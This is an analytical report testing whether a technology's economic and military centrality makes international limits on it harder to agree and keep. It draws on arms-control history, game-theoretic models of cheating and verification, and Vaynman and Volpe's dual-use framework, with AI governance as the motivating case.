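# Are the Most Valuable Technologies the Hardest to Govern? Nuclear Weapons, Fossil Fuels and AI

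## The claim and how it can be tested

International governance of technology is the effort by states to agree on limits to what they and their companies may build, test, use or release. Governments have agreed to limits on exploding bullets, land mines, blinding lasers, chemical and biological weapons, nuclear missiles and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They have negotiated over coal, oil and gas for decades but achieved much less. No higher authority can force states to comply. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can check, points out that states rely instead on reciprocity, in which each keeps to a limit as long as the others appear to do so.

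One explanation for this uneven record is that states give up technologies they can do without. A technology's centrality is the degree to which a state's wealth, science and military strength depend on it. The centrality claim is that, other things equal, greater centrality makes international limits on a technology harder to agree on and to keep. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a blunt version of this claim from an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who writes that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization will find it very difficult to restrain at all.

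The claim has stronger and weaker versions, and evidence that refutes one may not refute another. In the strongest version, a technology's centrality determines whether states limit it. They limit technologies they can do without and never seriously limit those they can't. One clear case of states keeping to demanding limits on a highly central technology would refute this version.

The moderate version is harder to refute because it holds only "other things equal". In an apparent counterexample, easy inspection or a shared fear may have offset the technology's centrality. Testing this version means comparing technologies that differ in centrality but are alike in most other respects, and there are few such pairs in history.

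The conclusion that AI will be the hardest technology to govern because it is the most central is an inference from the moderate version of the claim. That version applies only when other things are equal, so it cannot by itself rank technologies that differ in other ways. The inference needs two more premises, that AI is in fact more central than, say, fossil fuels, and that nothing else about AI makes up for the difference.

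### What makes a technology central

A technology can be central to the economy, science or defence without being central to all three. Railroads were central to the American economy of the late nineteenth century because they let workers move, let manufacturers produce at scale and carried perishable food to distant cities. Recombinant DNA, a set of techniques for cutting and joining genetic material, is central to science because much of modern biology depends on it. Radar was central to air defence in the 1930s and 1940s. Nuclear warheads matter enormously to the states that own them but add almost nothing to economic output, whereas oil powers both economies and armies.

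*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) addresses the related question of which technologies deserve the attention of the highest levels of government. It defines an asset's strategic level as its importance times its externality times its nationalization. Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or harm that the firm or military branch making the decision does not take into account, so the state has to. Nationalization here means the degree to which the benefit or harm falls on one nation and not equally on its rivals, rather than public ownership. Because the terms are multiplied, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so it is not strategic despite its importance. Basic medical research has large externalities, but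 they reach rivals too, so it scores low on nationalization.

On this account, the relevant externalities arise from barriers to entry that build up over time (aircraft engines), spillovers across a whole economy or military (electricity), or supplies that an enemy can cut off. For example, Germany's explosives industry in the First World War needed nitrates, and Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply. Oil has all three features.

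Only the first term of the formula corresponds to centrality, so using the whole formula to measure centrality would be misleading. Ding and Dafoe note that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if states already take full account of the weapons' effects. The third term, rivalry, is separate from centrality and may turn out to matter a great deal.

Their point that a technology's strategic level is not intrinsic to it does carry over. They date their examples: electricity from 1890 to 1920, radar from 1930 to 1945, and nitrates from 1914 to 1918. During the First World War, German chemists reduced their country's dependence on Chilean nitrates by making nitrogen compounds synthetically. A claim about a technology's centrality therefore needs to specify a date. It also needs to specify a state, because land powers and naval powers depend on different things.

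Governments also misjudge what they depend on. During the American rivalry with Japan in the 1980s, US officials worried about a high-tech trade deficit, but their category of "office and computing machines" included scales and cash registers. When an analyst counted high-tech products instead of high-tech industries, a $17 billion deficit for 1985 to 1988 became a $3.5 billion surplus. Negotiators act on what their governments believe, so testing the claim requires evidence of what governments believed at the time as well as output figures.

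### What counts as hard to govern

We can judge how hard a technology is to govern by whether states agree to limit it, how deep the limit is, which states join, whether those include the states that have most of the technology, and whether members keep to the limit. The number of declarations signed does not measure any of these.

Depth needs the most care. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They accept earlier scholars' finding that states comply with most treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations, but reject those scholars' conclusion that punishment matters little.

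They give the analogy of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching do harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and fifteen in a district that cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either. But she hasn't checked what the orchestras were playing, and an orchestra short of rehearsal chooses easier pieces, such as Haydn rather than Mahler. States choose their treaties much as orchestras choose their pieces, so high compliance may only mean that the treaty required little.

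A small model shows why they would choose this way. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and consider cutting them together. As the cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from mutual compliance, so each side must threaten a longer punishment (a return to high tariffs) to deter the other from cheating. In the paper's example, a 5 percent cut requires a threat of two periods of punishment, and even a threat to punish forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and can't be carried over to other fields, but the general pattern is more useful. If a more central technology offers a bigger reward for cheating, which seems likely, then the same punishment should support only shallower agreements as centrality grows. The centrality claim therefore follows fairly directly from the model, though Downs and colleagues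 were writing about enforcement and not about the value of technologies.

Some Cold War arms control treaties were shallow. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. SALT II left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Good compliance with limits like these is weak evidence of restraint. The later START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent and was plainly deeper, but its depth is uncertain because the Soviet Union, whose building plans would have provided the baseline, soon dissolved. More generally, nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, and the available substitutes (the level at signing, or the trend before it) are crude.

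A treaty can also be deep and badly kept. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which capped the size of warships, was very ambitious for an arms agreement, but its parties broke it repeatedly. One Japanese and one Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Deep treaties may also have fewer members. Downs and colleagues suggest that the founders of demanding agreements may leave out the states most likely to defect, but admit that they do not know whether this trade-off between depth and membership is real. It therefore seems better to keep the measures separate than to add them into one score.

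### How value could turn into difficulty

Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. Under the old fisheries agreements, governments saw little reason to press their own fishermen to obey catch limits that foreign fishermen were likely to break. A state is more tempted to free ride when it would lose more by restraining itself.

Relative gains are gains that a state measures against those of a rival. A state might refuse a limit that would make both sides safer because its rival would gain more. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, draws a similar distinction between the positive-sum elements of a technology, from which everyone can benefit, and the zero-sum elements, where one side's benefit is another's loss. Cooperation is harder to maintain where the zero-sum elements dominate, because each party has more reason to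 defect. This depends more on rivalry than on value, since a technology could be very valuable to every state without setting them against each other.

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Fibre-optic cable, for example, carries ordinary data and has also improved missile guidance. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, has uses across most of the economy, and Ding and Dafoe report that leading economists put AI in this class. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) stresses that verification is a separate hurdle from reaching agreement, because states could settle on rules for AI and still struggle to confirm that anyone follows them.

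These concepts overlap, which makes their effects harder to separate in a test. Wide civilian and military use makes a technology more central, but it also makes cheating easier to hide. If states then fail to limit the technology, either its centrality or the difficulty of detecting cheating could explain the failure.

### Two traps

Testing the claim requires comparing valuable technologies that states failed to limit with technologies of low centrality. States may usually fail to limit technologies of every kind, in which case centrality explains none of the failures.

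Synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things, counts against any simple version of the claim. Its products are only starting to reach the market, no united industry lobby defends it and, on Rabitz's account, governments have not tied it to their core interests. If low centrality were enough, limits should have come fairly easily. So far, though, states have produced mostly non-binding measures, such as World Health Organization guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. Rabitz attributes this to uncertainty about what the technology will do and the concentration of research in China and a handful of industrialised countries. The case is an imperfect test because the United States has resisted rules that would burden its firms, which suggests some regard for the technology's future value.

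The same theory implies that age is a confounder. New technologies get shallow rules because states are uncertain and unequally equipped. Once economies, laws and habits have grown around a technology (lock-in), new rules make only small adjustments to existing practice. Successful technologies also tend to become more central as they age. Comparing a young, marginal technology with an old, central one therefore mixes the effect of age with the effect of value.

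The other mistake, and probably the easier one to make, is circular reasoning. If a historian explains a ban on one chemical by saying that industry could do without it after all, and treats the failure to ban another as proof that it was indispensable, then no outcome could count against the claim.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) scores coordination problems, from antibiotic resistance to AI, on five conditions, one of which is the difficulty of enforcement. It then multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. A condition that is solved or absent scores zero, which makes the whole index zero, so a severe problem that states overcame would look like no problem at all. The index ranks transformative AI above nuclear security and climate change, but this is not independent evidence that AI will be hard to govern, because one of the inputs is a judgement about how hard enforcement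 will be.

The remedy is to assess centrality before looking at the outcome, based on how much output, research or fighting power depended on the technology when negotiations opened and what the known substitutes cost at that date. If a cheap substitute was already on sale, centrality was low from the start. If companies developed one because they expected a limit on the technology, then governance lowered centrality, rather than low centrality making governance easier.

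Comparisons within one industry also help, because they hold centrality roughly constant. From 1954 an international rule limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks. Ports could then bar or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The rules restricted the dumping of oil, not its use, so this case is poor evidence about limits on the use of a central technology. But the change in the rule's design greatly improved compliance even though oil had not become less valuable.

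### Three views

One view is that advantage defeats restraint, so a technology's centrality is the best guide to whether limits on it will hold. A rival view is that the main obstacle is confirming that states comply without exposing their secrets. How hard this is depends on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely the technology is used. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts this second view for AI in general and expects arms control there to fail, but argues that control of the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could succeed. This exception rests on a third view, that shared danger can outweigh advantage once each state fears the technology enough.

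*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* combines parts of all three views in one list. According to the list, arms control is more likely to succeed where the line between banned and permitted weapons is clear, where a weapon's horror outweighs its military value, where states can check one another, and where fewer states have to agree. The list is sensible, but it cannot settle the dispute, because a weapon of little use may also be horrible and easy to inspect. The views disagree about which variable best predicts whether limits hold, so the informative cases are those where the variables predict different outcomes, such as a valuable technology that inspectors can easily monitor or a marginal one that they cannot.

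## The view that advantage defeats restraint

A government loses more by giving up a valuable technology than by giving up a marginal one, and it has more to fear from a rival who cheats. Supporters of the centrality claim start from this and add that powerful groups at home will usually oppose the sacrifice, and that nobody can be sure how large it will be.

### Why value might block limits

The reward for breaking a limit grows with the value of the technology, as the tariff model suggested. A state gains little by hiding a few marginal weapons but might win the next war by hiding a decisive one. Even when two states would both prefer to comply, either may break the limit first because it knows what the other could gain by cheating and fears being left behind.

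Between rivals, one side's gain is the other's loss. The 2018 essay *The Purposes of Arms Control* lists advantage as one of three purposes, alongside disarmament and stability. States pursue advantage by seeking stricter limits on a rival than on themselves, or equal limits on weapons that would help the rival more. In the naval negotiations between the world wars, for example, the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten allowed to each of them. If both sides bargain this way over something that matters greatly to them, there may be no terms that both would accept.

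Some American strategists think this rules out serious limits today. In a foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), the former defence official Keith Payne argues that hostile authoritarian states will not give up power they consider critical to their goals. Trachtenberg (2025) applies the argument to Russia and China, whose military buildups he believes support a drive for global dominance. Both attribute the refusal to the rivals' aims as well as to the value of the weapons, so a government with modest aims might give up the same weapons.

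Governments also answer to people who depend on the technology. Companies that make it, armed services that use it and regions whose economies rely on it can make it politically damaging for leaders to accept a limit, even when the country as a whole would benefit. *The Purposes of Arms Control* reports the familiar charge that arms makers lobby for confrontational policies because these justify buying more weapons. It also reports the reply that arms industries grow out of existing quarrels between states, which would make the lobby more a result of those quarrels than a cause.

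A limit can hurt leaders politically at home even when their country does not depend on the technology. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* argues that negotiated restraint becomes impossible when leaders expect compromise to hurt them at home more than it benefits them. It attributes that harm largely to partisan polarization in the United States, which could block a limit even on a weapon that few Americans make or use.

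Finally, states keep their options open in case a technology has uses that nobody has discovered yet. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates considered a complete ban on dropping projectiles from balloons. Jensen (2015), in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling*, a study of how the law of armed conflict (LOAC) guides new weapons, says they settled for a five-year ban because they did not know what the technology would become. The 1907 conference renewed the ban until the close of the next conference, but Germany, France and Russia did not join. The First World War began before that conference could meet, and both sides bombed from the air.

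A century later, the George W. Bush administration reasoned similarly about arms control in general. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), it considered formal treaties dangerous if they hindered any capability that the United States might need against future competitors. The desire to keep such options open should be strongest for general-purpose technologies, which have the most uses left to discover. But uncertainty about a technology's future uses can also help negotiators. The delegates of 1899 accepted a temporary ban on bombing from the air, which was probably easier because no army yet relied on it.

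### A two-state example

The following example, invented for this report along with its numbers, distinguishes two kinds of advantage that people tend to group together as "value."

Two states decide, round after round, whether to develop a technology or hold back. A state that develops it gains an absolute benefit b, such as faster growth or better medicine, whatever the other state does. If only one state develops it, that state also gains a from its lead, and the other loses a. Each state that develops it also does harm h to both states. The table shows the payoff in one round to the state whose choice is on the left.

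| | The other state holds back | The other state develops |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds back** | 0 | −a − h |
| **Develops** | a + b − h | b − 2h |

In either column, a state gets a + b − h more by developing than by holding back. If a and b are both 2 and h is 3, a lone developer gets 1, compared with 0 under joint restraint, so each state is tempted to develop. If both do, each gets −4.

Repetition can rescue the limit. Suppose that each state holds back as long as the other does, and that after any breach both develop forever. A breach then earns a + b − h once and costs 2h − b in every later round. Let w be the weight that a state puts on the next round, so that with w = 0.8 a payoff next round counts for 80 percent of the same payoff now. The later losses add up to (2h − b) × w/(1 − w). Restraint holds if they are at least as large as the one-time gain, which works out as:

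w ≥ (a + b − h) / (a + h)

When a = 2, b = 2 and h = 3, the threshold is 0.20. Raising a to 10 increases it to 0.69, and raising b to 5 instead increases it to 0.80. Both kinds of advantage therefore make a limit harder to keep, as the centrality claim predicts. A government that expects to lose office or go to war soon might meet a threshold of 0.20 but not one of 0.80.

The two kinds of advantage have different effects when they are large. As long as b is less than 2h, the threshold stays below 1 however large a becomes, because the lead disappears when both states develop. Two sufficiently patient rivals could therefore still keep the limit. But once b reaches 6 (with h still at 3), joint restraint no longer beats joint development, so the two states have no shared interest in a limit. The two cases may look the same to an outsider, since neither produces a treaty, but the states miss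 a limit that would benefit them both only in the first case. Third parties who suffer the harm may still want a limit in the second.

These thresholds rest on assumptions that favour restraint. Permanent retaliation is the harshest punishment available in the example, and both states notice a breach at once. Slower detection would give a cheat more rounds alone in the lead. The example also assumes that the victim can still retaliate. If a one-round lead stopped the other state from ever catching up, the threat of retaliation would deter neither state.

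Greater harm, however, lowers the threshold, and doubling a, b and h together leaves it unchanged. In this example, a technology that is twice as valuable and twice as dangerous is therefore no harder to limit, which is why the centrality claim needs the qualifier "other things equal".

### Watts's history of weapons law

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) surveyed attempts to limit weapons from poison to nuclear bombs and asked why some succeeded. He proposed six criteria, including three that tend to make a weapon resist regulation. Effectiveness is how well the weapon lets an army impose its will on an enemy. Deployment is how far armed forces have already bought it and built it into their operations. Disruptiveness is how far it threatens the existing military or social order.

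Notoriety, meaning public disgust, makes a weapon easier to limit. States have also been readier to ban weapons that lack medical compatibility, meaning that field hospitals can't treat the wounds by their usual methods. Novelty has a mixed record. States accepted early limits on aerial bombardment and chemical weapons but resisted them for submarines and nuclear weapons. Watts links this mixed record to the attitudes of military officers, who often attended the conferences of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where their views on weapons carried great weight.

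Watts thinks effectiveness may be the most important of the six, and he describes two kinds. Some weapons can hit enemies who were previously out of reach. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons, for example, can reach soldiers inside fortifications, and states have restricted their use near concentrations of civilians but kept them for use against enemy forces. Others can win wars outright, and nuclear weapons are his main example.

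Weapons that injure with fragments X-rays can't detect, such as glass, are at the opposite end. States agreed to ban them in 1980 without much dispute, and 115 had joined by the time Watts wrote. No army is known to have deployed such weapons widely. The agreement is shallow because its members gave up almost nothing. Watts suspects that the bans on chemical and biological weapons also owe much to those weapons' limited military value.

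Jensen's best-known case of failed restraint is the crossbow, which he concludes was "too useful to constrain". By the eleventh century a crossbow bolt could pierce even the best-equipped knight's armour, and a soldier needed little training to shoot one, so the weapon threatened the mounted nobility. Most accounts say that Pope Innocent II tried to ban it at the Second Lateran Council in 1139. Yet from the late twelfth century until the fourteenth it was the dominant handheld missile weapon in most of western Europe, and some cities made owning one a condition of citizenship.

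The evidence for this story is weaker than its fame suggests. In the translation that Watts quotes, the council condemned the art of "slingers and archers" against Christians and did not mention crossbows. According to one commentary, the council meant betting on archery at tournaments. Watts reports this reading in a footnote and admits that he lacks the background to judge it. If it is correct, the council may not have banned crossbows at all. Even on the usual account, the ban was a church decree and not an agreement between rulers, so it is poor evidence about limits that depend on reciprocity. However, the crossbow's power against armour was clear before 1139, so we do not have to infer its advantage from the ban's failure, which would be circular.

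Submarines provide better evidence, because governments wrote rules for them three times in fourteen years. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, the American delegate Elihu Root proposed that a submarine should stop and search a merchant ship before seizing it, and should bring the crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. A submarine that could not follow these rules would have to let the ship go. The American delegation received 400,000 letters and telegrams supporting restraints on submarines and 4,000 supporting their free use, but the resulting treaty never entered into force because France did not ratify it.

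At the London Naval Conference of 1930, Britain argued for a complete ban on submarines. Japan and other states opposed the ban, and the conference revived Root's rules instead. A 1936 agreement restated the rules and, according to Hoffman's *Legal Aspects of Submarine Warfare*, bound 48 nations. No major naval power kept to them in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, the head of the German navy, had violated them, but it did not punish him for it. The Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* notes that states have made no new treaty specifically on submarine warfare since the interwar years.

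Although many states joined, the submarine rules clearly failed if judged by whether states observed them. Difficulty in detecting violations does not seem to explain the failure, because the major navies broke the rules openly and on a large scale. Watts cites the military lawyer W. Hays Parks, who thinks the rules may have been doomed because submarines were so effective.

But Parks also argues that the rules' sponsors were trying to make submarines obsolete through humanitarian law, having failed to do so through arms control. Britain still had a large surface fleet to protect, and the rules would have hurt Britain much less than navies that relied on submarines to threaten that fleet. The case therefore supports the mechanism of relative gains at least as well as it supports the idea that states keep whatever is useful.

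Other cases in the survey fit the centrality claim less well. Armies had deployed landmines and cluster munitions in great numbers, yet long campaigns produced treaties banning both. The United States, Russia and China, which had invested heavily in these weapons, were especially resistant to the bans. The claim is therefore a better guide to which states joined than to whether a treaty was possible.

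Britain's response to the 1899 ban on expanding bullets suggests that states may also accept limits on a valuable weapon if the limits exempt the uses they value most. British delegates called the bullets essential for colonial warfare, but Britain joined the ban in 1907. The ban applied only to wars among its members, so Britain could keep using the bullets in colonial wars.

Watts qualifies his theory heavily. He accepts that political, cultural or religious factors may matter more than the weapon's own properties, and that timing and personalities can decide the result. States may reject a ban on a weapon but accept rules on its use. By his theory, poison should have been hard to regulate because it is so disruptive, yet states have long condemned it. Watts suggests that poison disrupted politics, through assassination, more than battle.

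He weighs the six criteria by judgement rather than by fixed weights, so it is hard to say what record would have proved him wrong. His subject is also the law of war, which governs how armies fight. He rates nuclear weapons as extremely resistant to regulation even though the superpowers signed treaties limiting their numbers.

Watts later applied his criteria to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous weapons* (2016). He judged a meaningful limit or ban unlikely in the near future, and gave particular weight to uncertainty about how effective the weapons would be. That fits the hedging mechanism, but it also shows how open the criteria are to interpretation. If states have grounds to resist limits both when a weapon is proven effective and when its effectiveness is uncertain, only weapons they already know to be of little use would score well on the effectiveness criterion.

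### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray concluded that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, summarises the argument of Gray's book *House of Cards* (1992). Hostility between states drives them to arm and creates the need for limits, but it also prevents them from agreeing on limits that matter. If relations become friendly, agreement is easy, but the weapons no longer pose much danger.

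The recent record fits this pattern. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 after Russian violations. Both countries then left the Open Skies Treaty, and Russia suspended New START (American Academy of Arts & Sciences, 2024). New START has since expired. Harold Brown, US defence secretary under President Carter, also thought that political relations shaped arms control much more than the reverse.

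Gray, however, attributes the difficulty of limiting a technology to hostility between states, not to the technology's value. The United States seeks no treaty to limit French nuclear weapons, though France values them highly. In the two-state example, growing hostility raises a, since each state cares more about falling behind, but it need not change b. If Gray is right, the same technology could be easy to limit in one decade and nearly impossible in the next.

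One reply is that rivals have accepted substantial military limits while they were still rivals. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited fortified bases in the Pacific as well as warships. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet missile defences. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains such agreements by arguing that a treaty can make war less likely and also serve a state's competitive aims, so its supporters can want it for different reasons.

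Dodge objects that the Soviet Union greatly increased the number and lethality of its strategic warheads after the 1972 agreements. This is a good reason not to treat signing a treaty as restraint, although the SALT limits were loose enough to permit much of that growth. Gray's defenders could also say that the INF Treaty came when relations were already improving.

That defence risks circular reasoning, unless historians judge how hostile two states were before looking at whether their negotiations succeeded.

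*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) adds another complication to the reply to Gray. In the START negotiations both superpowers claimed to seek strategic stability but disagreed about what a stabilising treaty would contain. The 1991 treaty reflected Washington's version and helped tip the nuclear balance against Moscow. Rivals can therefore agree to deep cuts while still competing, and the weaker side may lose more from the agreement.

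A weaker state may still prefer such a treaty to a race it expects to lose. Russia, whose own engineers had developed small exploding bullets, called the conference that banned them in 1868. Watts reports that some historians suspect Russia feared an arms race it could not afford.

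## The view that the obstacle is checking compliance

Two rivals may both want a limit and still fail to agree on one, because neither can confirm that the other is keeping to it. Inspections could help, but inspectors who search a factory for banned missiles also learn how it makes the permitted ones and how an enemy might destroy it. On this view, the technology's value matters less than whether inspectors can learn enough about compliance without learning too much about everything else.

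### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this problem with two states. One could arm in secret, and the other offers it concessions not to. In each round the first state may pay a cost k to seek a new weapon, which it obtains with probability λ. If it succeeds, the other state learns of the weapon at once. If it fails, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ. In either case the deal ends and the cheat loses the concessions, which are worth at most S. Leaving out the discount on later rounds, the first state will keep to a deal if:

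(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than if the other state caught and punished it. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, λ is 0.1, k is 1 and G is 40. The other state then has to detect at least 22 percent of failed attempts. If G doubles to 80, the minimum rises to 67 percent. So value still matters in this model, because a more valuable weapon requires closer monitoring.

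A state can monitor a rival with its own spies and satellites. If these are good enough, the two can make a deal without inspections. If not, the rival has to open its territory to inspectors, which raises τ but may also expose its weaknesses. If inspections expose too much, the inspecting state will do better by attacking, or by arming to exploit what it has learned, than by keeping the deal. The states therefore make a deal only if some level of access would expose cheating without endangering the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

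Their most surprising result is that when inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, some deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheats is in the same position as one that arms openly without a deal. The deal leaves neither side weaker and saves both the cost of arming. If this is right, military advantage alone never rules out a limit.

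The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that arming takes many rounds, so a monitor can see the effort well before it succeeds. The result would not apply to a technology that gave a decisive lead in a single step. The second is that arming only shifts bargaining power between the two states, so it is pure waste for them taken together. The model therefore leaves out the economic value that states may lose by restricting a technology, as Coe and Vaynman recognise in a footnote about motor vehicles. The great powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the ban would have sacrificed the vehicles' value to the economy.

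### Adding slow detection to the two-state example

The two-state example in the previous section assumed that each state notices a breach at once, so a cheat spends only one round alone in the lead. Suppose instead that it spends n rounds there before the other state responds. It earns a + b − h in each of those rounds and loses 2h − b in every round afterwards. Restraint now holds if:

wⁿ ≥ (a + b − h) / (a + h)

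The right side is the old threshold, so the new threshold is its nth root. When a = 2, b = 2 and h = 3, cheating that goes unseen for five rounds raises the threshold from 0.20 to about 0.72. When detection was immediate, raising a from 2 to 10 increased the threshold almost as much, to 0.69. Both changes together raise it to 0.93, which few governments would meet.

Faster detection lowers the threshold. If a is 10 but the other state responds after a quarter of a round, and payoffs build up evenly over time, the threshold falls to 0.23. Good monitoring can therefore offset a very large military lead by one state. But it does not change b, the benefit that both states would give up, so it cannot help once b reaches 2h and they no longer share an interest in a limit.

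### Three negotiations over inspections

Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in three rivalries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspections were unnecessary because it would soon hear of a new one. Espionage could miss small excesses in tonnage, which is consistent with the oversized cruisers of that period, but governments considered such excesses marginal.

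A limit on aircraft, by contrast, required inspections, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections because they would expose how dangerously low its stocks of war material were. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that if the "bareness of the cupboard" were revealed, France might doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

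The negotiations over the INF Treaty are better evidence, because the inspection plan changed while the weapons stayed much the same. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators asked to inspect only one production plant. They also devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide incompetence. Relations were also improving, but the redesign at least removed an objection that both governments had raised.

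In Iraq the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He had none and had suspended the programmes by 1996, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the security office that guarded him, which had also hidden the weapons programmes. He had good reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and Washington was trying to overthrow him. The United States invaded in 2003. This case supports the trade-off, but it also shows that the trade-off is much more severe between hostile states, because information about a ruler's movements is far more dangerous to him when the government that holds it wants him gone.

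Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending, because the rivals might have armed heavily even with perfect inspections.

### Distinguishability and integration

If inspection is the problem, some technologies should be much easier to limit than others. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that nearly all military technology has some civilian use, so calling a technology dual-use explains little. They replace the label with two variables.

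Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions differ physically, in how they are developed, and in where and how people deploy them, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that a cargo ship lacks. Some biological agents, by contrast, are microscopic and have both peaceful and military uses. When the two uses look alike, a state can disguise cheating as civilian activity, so its rivals need more monitoring.

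Integration is how widely a technology is used within the armed forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, because cheap technologies spread further. They score military and civilian integration separately. Integration makes inspections riskier. Inspectors who examine one kind of drone may find weak points in others that share its parts, and may see whatever else the army keeps at the same base. Even a visit to a civilian drone factory could reveal trade secrets or show how many military drones the country could build in a war.

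The two variables produce four combinations:

| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Niche** | Best prospects, with few constraints on monitoring. Agreements in 2 of 2 episodes | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections of a narrow set of activities. Agreements in 3 of 6 |
| **Integrated** | Modest prospects, with national intelligence or restricted inspections. Agreements in 16 of 16, 3 of them imposed on defeated powers | Worst prospects, a "dead zone" where states reject most options. Agreement in 1 of 5, without verification |

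States need inspectors for niche technologies that are hard to distinguish, but they can admit them safely. This is how Vaynman and Volpe explain the intrusive inspections of civilian nuclear plants. States can't safely admit inspectors for integrated technologies, but they seldom need to if the technology is easy to distinguish. The two problems occur together only in the dead zone, where technologies are both integrated and hard to distinguish.

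### The 29 episodes

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms since the industrial revolution. They wrote a case study of each and split five of the cases into two periods because the technology's characteristics had changed, making 29 episodes. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one moderately supported it, five were neutral and none counted against it.

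Among integrated technologies, all 16 episodes in which outsiders could easily tell the uses apart had some agreement. The technologies included aircraft, artillery, warships and armoured vehicles. In eight of these episodes, states relied entirely on their own intelligence to check compliance. In others, they confined inspectors to certain places. The Korean Armistice, for example, let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

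The three imposed agreements covered airships, railcars and torpedoes. A defeated state has to accept inspections however much they reveal, so these cases are weak evidence of what rivals will agree to freely. Even imposed inspections may not be enough. In the online appendix to *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe describe how Allied inspectors in Germany after the First World War struggled to tell military machine tools from ordinary ones. The firm Rhein-Metall produced artillery under the guise of railway development.

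The five integrated technologies that were hard to distinguish were cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones after 2006, space technology after 1970 and biotechnology after 1953. Only biotechnology had an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification provisions.

These results fit poorly with a simple version of the centrality claim. If integration is a rough measure of how much a state depends on a technology, agreements should be rarer for integrated technologies. In Vaynman and Volpe's coding they are more common, occurring in 17 of 21 episodes for integrated technologies and 5 of 8 for niche ones. Agreements are much more closely associated with distinguishability, occurring in all 18 episodes where it was high and 4 of the 11 where it was low.

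### Long-range rockets

Cases that change over time are more informative than the totals, because the technology and the states involved stay roughly the same. In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences. American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space facilities. But according to a 1962 estimate, the Soviet civilian and military programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted to inspect space rocket factories as well as missile factories, to be told of every launch and to examine rockets before they flew. The Soviet Union refused and the talks failed.

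By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket looked different. Space launchers had grown larger to carry heavier payloads. They still used liquid fuel and stood on open pads at well-known sites, while missiles sat in hardened silos. American analysts preparing a 1971 estimate could easily tell the Soviet programmes apart. In the SALT negotiations the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the superpowers agreed to limits.

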